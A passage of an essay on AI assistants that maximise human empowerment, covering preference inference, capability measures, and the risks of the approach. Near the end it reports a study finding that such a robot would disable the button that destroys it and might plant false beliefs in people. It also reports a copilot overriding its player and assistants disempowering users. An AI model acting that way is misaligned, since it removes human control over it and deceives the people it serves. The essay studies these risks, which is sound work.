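In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a separate test, a language model acting as the programmer solved difficult problems nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one given ordinary training on examples.

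The method treats predictable text as a sign that the programmer has little choice at that point. But she may have several good ways to write a function and always use the same one, just as Clare always stays in. Unpredictable text can mislead too, since an odd variable name may reflect a habit that the language model fails to predict. For code, these mistakes usually do little harm, because the programmer can reject a suggestion and type something else. The study achieved its aim of showing that people found the assistant more useful, but it didn't measure whether they could write programs they couldn't write before.

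### Wanting, managing and being able

One might hope that a more powerful AI system could work out what people want and can do by watching them for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it could not even separate what people want from how well they pursue it. They describe a person by

π = p(R)

where R is a reward function, which records how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, p, represents her reasoning, including all her biases, and turns R into her behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two.

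Suppose a woman could go out but always stays in. She may like staying in and be good at getting what she likes. She may like going out but be so bad at planning that she does the opposite every time. Or she may have no preference and stay in out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she does. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

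Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, fails here. If we reverse both a person's values and her planning, her behaviour stays the same, and the new explanation is hardly more complicated than the old one. The simplest explanations also include absurd ones, such as that she values exactly what she does and nothing else.

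This resembles the problem in the Italian study of women's activities, where swapping the effects on taste and ability left every prediction unchanged. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows which actions are available. Capability researchers usually don't, so they have a third unknown.

An assistant that maximises empowerment does not have to infer R. But Heitzig and Potham's version still needs p, because C(g) depends on how competently the person would pursue each goal. Behaviour alone reveals p no better than it reveals R. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they reason. People can judge one another's wishes and mistakes, often in similar ways, so they must share some of these assumptions.

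### What economists' methods could add

Heitzig and Potham describe their measure as inspired by Sen's capability approach, and call for a debate in AI like the one between its supporters and traditional welfare economists. They also cite a 2024 account of AI ethics by Alex John London and Hoda Heidari that uses the approach. But they think it is difficult to draw up a list of fundamental capabilities, so they count any condition a person might want to bring about. They mainly take from Sen a view of what matters. They assume people's abilities instead of estimating them, and the economists' methods would help with the estimation.

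Bounds carry over most directly to AI assistants. The information in a person's behaviour can't exceed her empowerment, so it is a lower bound. For an upper bound, we can suppose that she could bring about every outcome we haven't ruled out. Clare and Nadia would then both have between 0 and 1 bit of empowerment. An assistant that took the whole range into account would have a reason to keep Clare's door clear, even though she has never used it.

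An assistant can also create the evidence that exclusion restrictions require by changing what people can do without changing what they want. A robot in a care home could keep the garden door open beyond its usual hours on randomly chosen evenings. A resident's wishes would be the same, on average, on both kinds of evening. If she went out on four of the ten extra evenings and never on evenings without the extra opening, the closed door must have been stopping her. If she never went out, the robot still couldn't tell whether she preferred to stay in or couldn't manage the steps outside.

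The simplest remedy is to ask the user what she can do. Ellis and colleagues avoid asking what she intends because such questions interrupt her work, but an assistant can learn what she is able to do without asking what she wants. A question like "Can you manage these steps?" needs asking only occasionally, and the answer is useful whatever her goal is. If she never uses the garden, the assistant could ask whether something stops her or she would rather not go, a distinction also made in surveys of enforced lack. Her answer may still reflect an adaptive preference.

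### When the assistant changes the options

An AI assistant that overestimates what a person can do may change that person's options, because it acts on its estimates, whereas a survey interviewer who makes the same error does not. The assistant also tends to choose the actions whose benefits it has overestimated most. Suppose ten possible actions would each add exactly 1 bit to a person's empowerment, but the assistant's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The assistant will choose the action with the highest estimate, which will average about 1.8 bits, nearly twice the true benefit.

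Heitzig and Potham warn that a system might likewise learn a "convenient" but false model of human behaviour, which they call wishful thinking. As a partial safeguard, their robot favours actions with high scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. This limits the damage from errors but doesn't help the robot identify which estimates are wrong.

The assistant can also change the behaviour from which it learns. If it turned down Hanna's heating so that she went out on half her evenings instead of a tenth, the information in her behaviour would rise from 0.47 to 1 bit. She would have no new options, and her evenings at home would be worse. An assistant that used the maximum in the original definition would gain nothing from this, because Hanna's empowerment was already 1 bit.

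Even when an assistant measures someone's options correctly, increasing them can conflict with what that person wants to do. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover instead of landing. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that only tried to maximise their options might get in the way of that decision.

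Some of people's options concern the assistant itself. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a button that destroys it. In most of the cases they consider, the robot would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. They also find that a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more of their goals. Both actions would increase people's power by the robot's measure, although the first would remove a way to control it and the second would deprive people of accurate information.

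Real assistants may reduce people's options without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, reports what it describes as the first large-scale evidence that conversations with them can disempower users. It also warns that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may undermine users' long-term empowerment, and suggests that assistants could check in with users occasionally.

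Suppose an assistant plans every journey for a man who used to find his own way by bus. At first he can go to more places than before. After two years he has forgotten the routes, and without the assistant he can go to fewer. Whether his capability set has grown depends on whether we count options he has only while the assistant is working. Heitzig and Potham suggest designing the assistant to assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even against people's interests. It would then have a reason to make sure he could still get around by bus without it.
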